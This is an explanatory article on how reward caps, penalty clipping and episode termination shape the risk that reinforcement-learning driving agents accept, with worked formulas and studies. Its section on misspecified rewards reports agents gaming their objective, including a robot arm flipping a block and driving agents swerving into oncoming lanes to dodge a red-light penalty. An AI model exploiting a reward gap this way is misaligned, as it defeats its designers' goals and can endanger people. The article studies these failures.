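# Reward Capping and Penalty Clipping in Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Driving

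## What are reward caps and penalty clips, and where do they appear in driving simulators?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Researchers use this method to train driving agents in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. The agent usually gains reward for progress along a route and loses it for collisions, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules. Many designers also limit these amounts. A penalty clip sets the largest penalty a violation can bring, and a reward cap sets the most reward the agent can collect. Designers often add these limits to keep training stable, but a limit can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and a driving agent can then choose behaviour that ends in a crash.

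### How an agent learns from reward

A driving agent works in short time steps, often a tenth of a second long. At each step it receives the state, a description of the situation that includes its own speed, the shape of the lane and the positions of nearby cars. A policy, usually a neural network, maps that state to an action such as braking or steering left. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, a single number that may be negative. An episode is one drive, which ends when the car reaches the goal, runs out of time or meets some other terminating event such as a crash.

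Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, and not at the next reward alone. The textbook form, which Bista (2026) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum. With a smaller γ, distant rewards count for less: at γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its face value. Discounting shrinks part of the cost of a crash as well, since some of that cost lies in rewards the car would have collected later.

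The same policy can lead to different outcomes on different drives, so the agent maximises expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A crash enters this average in the same way as a late arrival, as a number multiplied by a probability.

Many methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual arrangement. The critic estimates V(s), the return still to come from state s. After each step, training compares that estimate with what happened next:

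A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the new state. Training makes the chosen action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the car crashes when the critic's estimate of the reward from the rest of the drive is 4 points. The crash carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode, so no reward can follow and V(s′) is zero. A is therefore −5 − 4 = −9, which includes both the penalty and the loss of the 4 points expected from the rest of the drive.

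### When the reward and the goal come apart

A reward function is misspecified if it ranks behaviours differently from how its designers would. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well under such a function but defeats its purpose. In one example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a poorly specified task rather than a fault in the learning algorithm. Such behaviour is still common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of which involved an agent exploiting a gap between the designer's goal and the stated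 objective.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalized them for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some agents avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their models in the CARLA simulator and found that about 16% were of this kind.

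*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a pair of reward functions is hackable. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. Limiting penalties creates a new reward function, so the theorem applies to the original and limited versions. Unless one of those exceptions holds, some change of policy raises the limited return while lowering the original one, but whether training finds such a change depends on the reward values and the environment.

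### Simulators and their reward terms

Driving simulators differ mainly in how much visual detail they render. Photorealistic simulators run slowly, as Sisask and colleagues note, while those that reduce traffic to objects such as vehicles and lanes can generate the large amounts of experience that reinforcement learning needs. CARLA is photorealistic and simulates city and highway driving in three dimensions, with weather, other traffic, cameras and laser scanners. nuPlan builds its scenes from real-world driving data and fills them with traffic that replays a recording or follows simple rules. Waymax also starts from recorded traffic, but runs on graphics processors and can simulate at least 128 road users together. GPUDrive (Kazemkhani, Pandva et al., 2024) simulates cars, cyclists and pedestrians at over a million steps per second, in scenes from a Waymo dataset of more than 100,000 recordings.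 PufferDrive, a rebuilt version of GPUDrive described in *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng et al., 2025), simulates many agents at once on Waymo and CARLA maps. During training, when learning also takes up processing time, PufferDrive reaches up to 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 50,000 for GPUDrive.

Reward functions for these simulators share a small set of terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Delavari and colleagues surveyed roughly 100 CARLA studies and found that the most common terms included collision penalties, speed control and penalties for straying from the lane centre. Rewards for reaching the goal, pointing along the road and steering smoothly were also common.

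Sparse reward terms apply only when an event such as a collision occurs, while dense terms apply at every step. Even a small dense term can add up. At ten steps a second, a discomfort penalty of 0.01 per step totals 6 points in a minute. A limit on the penalty for a single event does not limit this total.

In the Tartu study, an agent gains 0.25 points at each waypoint on its route. It loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient drawn at random between 0 and 1. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road has the same form but its own coefficient. The agent also loses up to 1 point for crossing a red light and up to 0.01 per step for harsh braking or cornering. Three small dense terms favour the lane centre, the right heading and a speed of at least 2.5 metres per second. The random coefficients produce a mixture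 of drivers, some of whom try hard to avoid collisions while others hardly react to them.

### Five kinds of limit

Suppose a car has earned 6 points, one per step, when it causes a crash with a full penalty of 20. With no limit and no discounting, its return is 6 − 20 = −14. The table shows the rule for each kind of limit and the resulting return, where r is the reward for one step, R is the positive reward earned, P is the penalty and G is the return.

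| Limit | Rule | Return after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step clipping, range −1 to 1 | r′ = max(−1, min(1, r)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Absolute cap of 5 | P′ = min(P, 5) | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Relative cap, total floored at zero | G′ = max(0, R − P) | 0 |
| Relative cap, factor m between 0 and 1 (here 0.5) | G′ = m × R | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Reward cap of 4 | R′ = min(R, 4) | 4 − 20 = −16 |
| Termination at step T | G = r₁ + … + r_T | −14, whatever would have come next |

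**Per-step clipping** limits each step's reward to a fixed range. Clipping the Tartu collision penalty would remove the effect of speed in many crashes. With C = 1, the penalty is 1.5 points for a collision at 5 metres per second and 3 points at 20 metres per second, but clipping the reward at −1 would reduce both penalties to 1 point.

Rescaling is a different operation, though it too yields rewards in a fixed range. highway-env's *Rewards*, the documentation page of an open-source set of simulated driving tasks, gives the basic formula

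R = a(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b·collision

where a and b set the weight of speed and of safety. The software then maps the result linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. A linear map keeps the order of good and bad steps, and a step with a large penalty still scores below a step with a small one. The documentation treats such scaling and shifting as harmless to the best policy. That is right when all episodes have the same length. Where a crash ends the drive, a constant added to every step favours longer drives, so the shift alters the trade-off. It also means that no step can take away points the car already has, and a crash costs only what the car fails to earn.

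An **absolute cap** holds the penalty to a fixed size, whatever the harm or the reward earned. A flat collision penalty, the simplest safety term in the literature, is capped this way by construction. Abouelazm and colleagues object that it penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative they review multiplies the penalty by the square of the speed plus 0.5, so faster collisions are penalized more. MetaDrive, another open-source simulator, uses a flat penalty. According to its reward documentation, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the standard environment by default gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 5 for hitting a vehicle or an object. The penalty replaces the step's other rewards and does not stack, so a car that hits a vehicle and a traffic cone in the same step loses 5 points, not 10.

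A cap of this kind can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy causes a crash with a full penalty of 20 on a fifth of its drives, and another causes a crash with a full penalty of 5 on half of its drives. Their expected penalties per drive are 4 and 2.5, so the second policy ranks higher. Capping the penalty at 5 lowers the first policy's expected penalty to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5, so the policy with the more severe crashes now ranks higher. This is a small example of the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

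A **relative cap** keeps the penalty from exceeding the reward earned, either in one step or in the episode so far. MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic scenes applies the per-step version by default, as a floor of zero on the step's reward. For example, a car that moves forward 0.3 metres while 2 metres off the recorded path and pointing 45 degrees away from it gains 0.3 points and loses 0.25 for position and 0.25 for heading. The floor raises the total from −0.2 to zero. Crash penalties are not affected because the code sets them after applying the floor, so hitting a vehicle, an object or a person still gives −1.

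A floor on an episode's total can apply throughout the episode or only at the end, and the two can give different results if the car keeps driving after a penalty. Suppose the car in the table earns 4 more points after its crash. If the floor applies throughout, the crash brings the total to 0 instead of −14, and the car finishes with 4. If the floor applies only at the end, the final total is max(0, 6 − 20 + 4), which is 0.

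Multiplying the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 has a similar effect to limiting a subtracted penalty, because the factor can at worst reduce the reward to zero. MetaDrive has an option to multiply each step's progress by 1 − 2d/w, held between 0 and 1, where d is the distance from the lane centre and w is the lane width. The factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane line. The source code of highway-env multiplies the rescaled reward by an on-road term, so a car off the road earns nothing. CARLA's driving score, a measure for comparing finished agents, multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction.

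A **reward cap** limits how much the agent can gain and leaves penalties at full size. GPUDrive gives 1 point for reaching the goal and by default nothing else, and it then removes the car from the scene, so no agent can collect more than 1. The Tartu reward for moving is a narrower case, in which a car that drives straight along its lane receives the same reward at 3 metres per second as at 15. Driving faster can still increase reward indirectly there, because the car reaches its next waypoint sooner.

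**Termination** ends the episode at an event such as a crash. Most people would think of it as a punishment. Sisask and colleagues justify it by analogy with real driving, where a collision ends the trip and any chance of further reward. In their simulator, a collision with a vehicle ends an agent's drive only if the agent's coefficient C is at least 0.5.

Termination limits losses as well as gains, because the agent can't incur further penalties once the episode ends. Ending the episode at the first crash keeps the return of the car in the table at −14, whereas a second crash with the same penalty would lower it to −34. Under the default settings in the *PufferDrive simulator guide* from Emerge Lab, the New York University research group that co-develops PufferDrive, every episode runs its full length despite any crashes. Each collision subtracts 1 point, so an agent that hits three cars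 can lose 3. GPUDrive users can choose whether a crash ends the episode. Delavari and colleagues also found CARLA studies that limit the loss directly by stopping an episode once the agent has accumulated a large negative reward.

This protection encourages crashing when the rest of the drive would bring more penalties than rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle under a reward function that penalizes lack of progress. Driving into the obstacle ends those penalties. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 per step and the collision penalty is 5, the total penalty for waiting exceeds the collision penalty after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second.

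An episode that ends on a time limit need not have this effect. The Tartu drives last 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and at the cut-off, training adds the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. The time limit therefore barely changes the return the agent learns from, whereas a crash that ends the episode sets all later reward to zero.

Designers often combine limits. MetaDrive's standard environment applies a flat crash penalty and also ends the episode, so a crash that would have set off a pile-up reduces the agent's total reward no more than a scraped bumper would at the same point in the drive.

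### A ten-kilometre trip

A hypothetical trip illustrates the effect of these rules. A car has 10 km to drive and earns 1 point per kilometre, without discounting, so an uneventful drive returns 10 points. At some point, the car can force its way into a tight gap in the next lane. This merge earns an extra 0.5 points but causes a crash with probability q. A car that merges without crashing finishes with 10.5 points.

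The return after a crash depends on the size of the penalty, how many kilometres the car has already driven, whether the crash ends the trip, and any limit in the reward function. Once those are fixed, merging and staying in lane normally have the same expected return at just one crash probability q, called the break-even risk. An agent that maximises expected return will merge if the true crash probability is below this value.

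## How large must a penalty be to make a risky manoeuvre not worth taking?

Suppose a crash during the merge ends the ten-kilometre trip and costs a fixed penalty of C points. Let g be the extra reward for merging and V the reward the car expects to earn on the rest of the route, with q still the crash probability. The car keeps the points it has already earned in either case, so they drop out of the comparison. Staying in lane brings V. Merging brings g + V if it succeeds and −C if it fails, so the agent gains by merging when

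(1 − q)(g + V) − qC > V

Moving the terms in q to one side gives g > q(g + V + C). The break-even risk is therefore

q* = g / (g + V + C)

If the gap opens after 4 km, then V = 6 and g = 0.5. With a penalty of 5, the break-even risk is 0.5/11.5, or about 4.3%, so the agent accepts up to one crash in 23 merges. With a penalty of 1,000, it is 0.5/1,006.5, or about 0.05%, which is one crash in roughly 2,000 merges. Capping a 1,000-point penalty at 5 makes the agent accept a risk nearly 90 times as high.

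A designer can also start from the risk and solve for the penalty:

C = g(1 − q)/q − V

The penalty must exceed 43.5 points to deter a merge with a 1% crash risk, 493.5 for a 0.1% risk, and nearly 500,000 for a one-in-a-million risk. When q is small, the required penalty is roughly g/q, so deterring a risk ten times smaller takes a penalty about ten times larger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) find the same scaling in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They argue that if ordinary drives score between −1 and 1 and an accident has probability p, the accident penalty must be far larger than 1/p, although penalties of that size make learning much noisier.

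The break-even risk applies to a single manoeuvre, but the chance of a crash grows with each one the agent attempts. Suppose the route offers ten such gaps, each with a 2% crash risk, and the penalty is 5. V is then at most 14.5 (10 points for distance and 4.5 for nine later merges), so the break-even risk never falls below 0.5/20, or 2.5%. Since each gap's risk is lower than that, the agent takes all ten and crashes on about 18% of its trips.

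### Near the destination and under discounting

As the car nears its destination, it has less reward left to lose in a crash, so the break-even risk rises. The table gives this risk for a merge worth 0.5 points.

| Crash penalty C | 10 km left | 6 km left | At the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.83% | 0.88% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

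Without a penalty, termination alone deters risky merges early in the trip but not at the end. With a penalty of 5, the agent tolerates almost three times as much risk at the destination as at the start. At a penalty of 1,000, the agent's position on the route hardly affects how much risk it tolerates.

V can also be negative, as for the car stuck behind an obstacle. If V = −4 and C = 5, the break-even risk is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports an extreme case from an early version of its experiments, in which a planner had to cross a map with hazards at the lowest cost. One algorithm steered towards the failure state because untried actions had low estimated costs and no further costs followed a failure. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for reaching a dead end.

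Discounting weakens the deterrent by shrinking V, sometimes to almost nothing. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with ten steps a second covers one metre per step, which earns 0.001 points. With γ = 0.99, all its future progress is worth only about 0.1 points, however many kilometres remain. With 6 km left and a penalty of 5, the break-even risk then rises from 4.3% to 8.9%, almost as high as at the destination.

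Discounting also shrinks the penalty itself if the crash comes after the decision that caused it. A driver who pulls out to overtake may not hit an oncoming lorry until several seconds later. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty of 5 counts for 3.0 points if the crash is five seconds away and 1.8 points if it is ten seconds away. The penalty would have to be 13.7 to count for 5 points at ten seconds, and about 102 at thirty seconds. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, so a cap that is adequate for immediate collisions may be too low for those that come later.

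### A scrape and a fatal crash at the same price

Suppose the full penalty is 20 for a scrape and 1,000 for a fatal crash, but a cap reduces both to 5. The car has 6 points still to come and can stay in its lane or move into one of two gaps, each of which earns 0.5. The first gap carries a 4% risk of a scrape and the second a 3% risk of a fatal crash. Either collision would lose the car 11.5 points, made up of the capped penalty, the 6 points still to come and the 0.5 for the gap. Compared with staying in lane, the first gap therefore has a value of 0.5 − 0.04 × 11.5 = 0.04 points and the second 0.5 − 0.03 × 11.5 = 0.155, so the agent chooses the gap that risks a fatal crash. Under the full penalties the values are −0.56 and −29.7, and the car stays in its lane.

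Since a cap can remove the effect of speed on the collision penalty, it can leave the agent no reason to brake before an unavoidable collision. If the reward function also includes a small penalty for harsh braking, as in the Tartu study, braking hard lowers the return.

### Where a safe alternative exists

For hazards that the car can avoid with certainty, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for systems in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. Failure can become inevitable before it happens, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

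The theorem needs a bound T on the time between leaving this kernel and failing. Given such a bound, there is a finite threshold C* with two properties. For any penalty above C*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where avoiding it is possible. Every such policy also earns as much as the best safe policy would, so raising the penalty further costs no performance. In discrete time, the threshold that the proof supplies is

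C* = [B + (a − b)/γ − W] / γᵀ

B is an upper limit on the reward the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. W is the lowest return, over all states in the kernel, for an agent that maximises its return while driving safely. The middle term compares a, the highest one-step reward for an unsafe action, with b, the lowest for a safe one. The penalty must be large enough that the best trajectory that ends in failure has a lower return than the worst safe one. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of a failure T steps away.

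A simpler version by Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, lends itself to calculation. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and after failing the agent loses c points at every step forever. The unsafe action can bring at most r_max for H steps and then −c per step, while a safe policy collects at least r_min per step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions are always better if

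c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Losing c at every step after a failure is equivalent to a single penalty of c/(1 − γ) on failure. Thomas and colleagues point out that a car needs to look ahead no further than the time it takes to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 3 seconds from 15 metres per second and in 6 seconds from 30. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a single penalty of about 35 is enough at the lower speed and about 83 at the higher. Smaller penalties may also work, because the calculation assumes the rewards that most favour the risky manoeuvre. If rewards are clipped at −1 per step, however, a crash that ends the episode incurs a penalty of at most 1, far below either figure.

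The penalty needed also depends on where the reward function gives reward. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains reward at the same rate while falling off the near edge. With their settings, falling is the better choice unless the penalty exceeds about 4.4. If the fall takes three times as long, the threshold rises to about 39, because the robot collects more reward on the way down and the penalty arrives later.

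Their second example is a simplified satellite that must hold a target altitude without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 point for resting exactly at the target, any penalty above zero is enough. When the researchers gave the point for being near the target altitude at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover could still collect reward on its way past. Penalizing high speeds and thruster use, with no positive reward, raised it to 136, because the satellite now lost points for staying in some safe states. Common driving rewards share both features, since a car earns points for progress even when it can no longer stop for an obstacle and may lose points while it waits safely.

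These theorems concern optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether they hold for the approximate policies that neural networks learn. Some training methods also reward randomness. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, adds a bonus for keeping several actions likely, scaled by a setting called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty gives perfect safety under such a bonus, because every action keeps some probability. If a safe and an unsafe action differ in value by 5 points and the temperature is 1, the policy picks the unsafe one about 0.7% of the time. A difference of 10 points cuts this to about 0.005%, so a cap that keeps the difference small makes unsafe choices more frequent. With a large enough finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is still safe, and designers often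 deploy only that action after training.

### Where some risk is unavoidable

A car can always avoid a parked vehicle, but another driver may hit the car however carefully it drives. When no policy can guarantee safety, the safest policy is the one with the lowest crash probability. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that makes this policy optimal whatever the other rewards are.

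The first example is a chain of four states in which every move costs 1 point. The unsafe state is one move from the start, and the goal is two moves away. If entering the unsafe state costs only the usual 1 point, the agent goes there, since reaching the goal would cost 2. A penalty above 2 makes the agent choose the goal instead. If the final move towards the goal sometimes fails, each new attempt costs another point, so the penalty must be larger.

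Two quantities capture this dependence. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and policies. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. To calculate it, Nangue Tasse and colleagues take any two policies, find the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and record the difference. The smallest such difference over all pairs of policies is the controllability, here written K. Optimal policies minimize the probability of failure if the penalty exceeds

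(r_max − r_min) × D / K

and also exceeds the largest ordinary loss in a single step. The result assumes no discounting and episodes that always end.

This bound can be extremely loose. Suppose the ten-kilometre trip takes 10,000 steps that each earn 0.001 points, and one possible merge earns 0.5 more but has a 1% crash risk. Then D is 10,000, K is 0.01 and the bound is 500,000 points. If the gap opens after 4 km, a penalty of 43.5 points is enough by the break-even formula. The bound is much higher because it must hold for every way of distributing rewards within the same range. *ROSARL* also presents its bound as exact, meaning that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies, but this merge is a counterexample.

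For driving, the role of K matters more than the exact figure. Real traffic has gaps of every size, and the crash risk of merging into them ranges down to almost zero. The smallest difference in safety between two policies is then also close to zero, and the sufficient penalty grows without limit as that difference shrinks. The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion, since q* is above zero for every finite C. As long as merging earns extra reward, some merges will be safe enough for the agent to take, and the penalty only determines how dangerous a merge it will accept.

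In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' tests, the agent estimated the penalty during training as the difference between the highest and lowest state values it had estimated so far. In a grid world with a patch of lava, they varied the chance that a random action replaced the agent's own. The learned penalty grew as movement became more random, but so did the failure rate, because the agent started next to the lava and could not rule out slipping into it. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three standard algorithms, including two designed to limit safety costs, learned short, risky routes that often ended in a collision. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often but earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same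 rule for setting the penalty.

When every option carries some risk, discounting can make the agent prefer the more dangerous one, however large the penalty. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of an immediate crash and another has a 20% chance of a crash ten seconds later. With γ = 0.99, ten steps a second and a crash penalty C, the expected discounted penalties are 0.10C and about 0.073C. The agent prefers the action with twice the crash risk, and raising C only strengthens the preference. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes that has the same problem. It yields a usable penalty only if the unsafe action's probability of failing soon, after discounting, is higher than the safe action's probability of ever failing.

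Whether an agent should minimize risk above all else depends on the task. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) compare a traveller going to a concert with climbers on Everest. The traveller may sensibly choose a cheap flight with a tight connection over a private jet, since missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. The climbers should first maximize their chance of avoiding a fatal accident and consider other factors only when choosing among equally safe plans. A finite penalty suits the traveller, and a large enough one also produces the climbers' policy. In the paper's finite-penalty model, the agent can give up and take the penalty whenever continuing would be at least as bad. This is reasonable for someone who can stay at home, but a driving agent that can only give up by crashing will crash in the same circumstances.

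Society accepts some risk in return for mobility. Suppose each trip has an unavoidable 1% chance of a crash at the start, a completed trip earns a reward of 10, a crash incurs a penalty of C, and staying parked earns zero. Driving then has a positive expected return only if 0.99 × 10 exceeds 0.01C, so C must be below 990. At 990 the two options are equally good, and above that the best policy is to stay parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use indifference points of this kind to check whether a reward function's tolerance for risk matches what people accept.

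A designer also cannot use a fixed penalty to hold the agent to a chosen accident rate. Massiani and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action that earns nothing and a rewarding action that leads to failure. The designer wants the agent to take the rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so every mixture of them is optimal, including one that always fails. Constrained learning, a different training method, limits the rate itself.

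### When an absolute cap is harmless

An absolute cap does no harm if the best policies under the capped penalty are also best under the full one. If taking risks brings no extra reward, this is true for a cap of any size. For example, a car that is rewarded only for arriving, with no discounting and no penalty for time taken, gains nothing from squeezing into a gap, so g and the break-even risk are both zero.

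Where a risky manoeuvre offers a gain, the cap must be high enough to deter it at the least favourable moment of the drive, when the gain is largest, the least reward is still to come and the delay before the crash is longest. If the only risky choice on the ten-kilometre trip is a merge with a 1% crash risk, a cap of 50 deters it everywhere, because the required penalty peaks at 49.5 at the destination. A cap of 5 is too low to deter it at any point on the trip. For hazards that the car can avoid with certainty, any cap above the threshold C* is harmless, even if a scrape and a fatal crash then receive the same penalty, because the best policy avoids both.

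When merges carry risks of every size, any cap below the full penalty makes some additional merges worthwhile. The cap is acceptable only if the risks the agent takes stay within what the designer can tolerate for each kind of crash separately. For a gain of 0.5 points, a designer who accepts a 1% risk of a scrape but only a 0.01% risk of a fatal crash needs penalties at the end of the route of about 50 for the scrape and 5,000 for the fatal crash. Any cap below 5,000 makes the agent too tolerant of fatal crashes, even if it leaves the penalty for a scrape unchanged.

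## Why do designers limit penalties?

The break-even formula gives penalties of hundreds or thousands of points, and far more where accidents are very rare. Many designers use much smaller ones because large penalties make the agent's estimates noisy and its updates erratic during training. An agent that still crashes often may also learn to stay parked to avoid large penalties.

### A one-in-a-billion accident

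Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the noise problem as a lemma. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability p and then returns −r, while every other drive returns something between −1 and 1. The variance of the return, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

Here pr² is what accidents contribute to the average squared return, and the bracket is the furthest the mean can be from zero. If p is small and r is at least 1/p, pr² is by far the larger term, so the variance is roughly pr². Deterring such accidents requires an r well above 1/p, so the variance is also well above 1/p.

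In one example, the probability of an accident is one in a billion. Even the minimum penalty of one billion points gives a variance of about a billion and a standard deviation of about 31,600 points, while ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. A penalty of ten billion raises the standard deviation to about 316,000.

Suppose the agent updates its policy after every 10,000 drives. Almost every batch contains no accident, so a reckless policy looks as good as a careful one. About once in 100,000 batches an accident occurs, and a one-billion-point penalty lowers that batch's average return by 100,000 points. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action in proportion to the return, so the agent sharply lowers the probability of everything it did on that drive, including the harmless actions. Subtracting a baseline, such as the critic's estimate, usually reduces this kind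 of noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it does not help here, because the agent would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents.

Capping the penalty reduces the noise from accidents, but it reduces the signal by the same factor. If accidents have probability p per drive and penalty r, they change the average return by pr and its standard deviation by about r√p, so the ratio is √p whatever the penalty. At one accident per billion drives, measuring the accident rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 accidents, or 100 billion drives, whether the penalty is 5 points or a billion. The cap does improve the estimates of everything else, because with a penalty of 5, accidents hardly affect the variance. The agent can then learn to merge smoothly from a modest number of drives. But the expected penalty is only five billionths of a point per drive, so the agent has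 almost no reason to avoid accidents.

This problem gets worse as accidents get rarer. The merging task in the same paper lasts about 250 steps, so at PufferDrive's top training speed of 300,000 steps per second, one graphics processor could simulate about 1,200 drives per second. If one drive in a billion ended in an accident, it would take about ten days to produce one accident and over two and a half years to produce 100. If one drive in a thousand did, 100 accidents would take less than a minute and a half. The lemma therefore gives little reason for a cap of 5 on an agent that still crashes once in a hundred drives. It is a strong argument against relying on penalties alone to prevent extremely rare accidents, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it to argue for hard safety constraints outside the learned policy.

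### Clipping in Atari agents

Per-step clipping became common for a reason unrelated to rare events. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. They wanted the same network design and settings to work for every game, but some games award single points and others award hundreds. During training they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, then tested the agents on the real scores.

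The main concern was the learning rate, which sets how far each error moves the network's weights. Larger rewards produce larger errors, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high for another. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that in ordinary training, doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. Values 1,600 times as large would make those updates more than 2.5 million times as large.

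Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as a pellet. The agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which is why clipping tends to give good results. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists clipping as one of the common ways an agent's training objective differs from the one its designers evaluate.

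Unlike Atari scores, driving rewards come in small, frequent amounts for progress, and the largest value is usually a rare penalty. If a car earns 0.001 points per step and loses 1,000 for a crash, clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves progress untouched and reduces the crash penalty by a factor of 1,000. The original Atari rule would be worse because it would turn each 0.001 into 1, so a single step of progress would cancel out a crash. The two rules give the same results on Atari games because the scores there are whole numbers.

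### Rescaling instead of clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called PopArt, which adjusts the scale of the network's predictions and leaves the rewards alone. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict. The network trains on the normalized value

(Y − μ)/σ

where Y is the original value. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ recovers a prediction in real points. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the weights w and the offset b of the last layer:

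w_new = (σ/σ_new)w  and  b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

This leaves every prediction unchanged when measured in real points, so changing the scale does not disturb what the network has learned.

PopArt also limits how large a normalized value can be. If each new value has a weight of β in the running averages, the normalized value's magnitude never exceeds √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β = 0.0001. Suppose returns have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when a crash brings −1,000. PopArt raises σ to about 10, and the network trains on a value of about −100. The same scaling shrinks a 0.5-point gain from a merge to about 0.05, so the crash is still 2,000 times as large as the gain. Clipping the crash penalty at −1 would have made it only twice as large.

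"Learning Values Across Many Orders of Magnitude" includes a test with rare, very large targets, which resemble the penalties for rare crashes. A network learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones, mostly between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a value of 65,535. Standard training needed a small learning rate to stay stable when the large value appeared, so it barely improved in between. PopArt, which rescales the targets and corrects the network's last layer to keep its outputs unchanged, could use a learning rate ten times as high and made much smaller errors overall. Rescaling without that correction led to large errors after each large value. The test was easier than driving because the large value always came with the same recognizable input and appeared at regular intervals.

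The main experiment compared PopArt with clipping on 57 Atari games, using the same learning algorithm. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Scores also rose sharply in Gopher and Centipede, and in Frostbite they rose from less than half the human level to nearly that level. Scores fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

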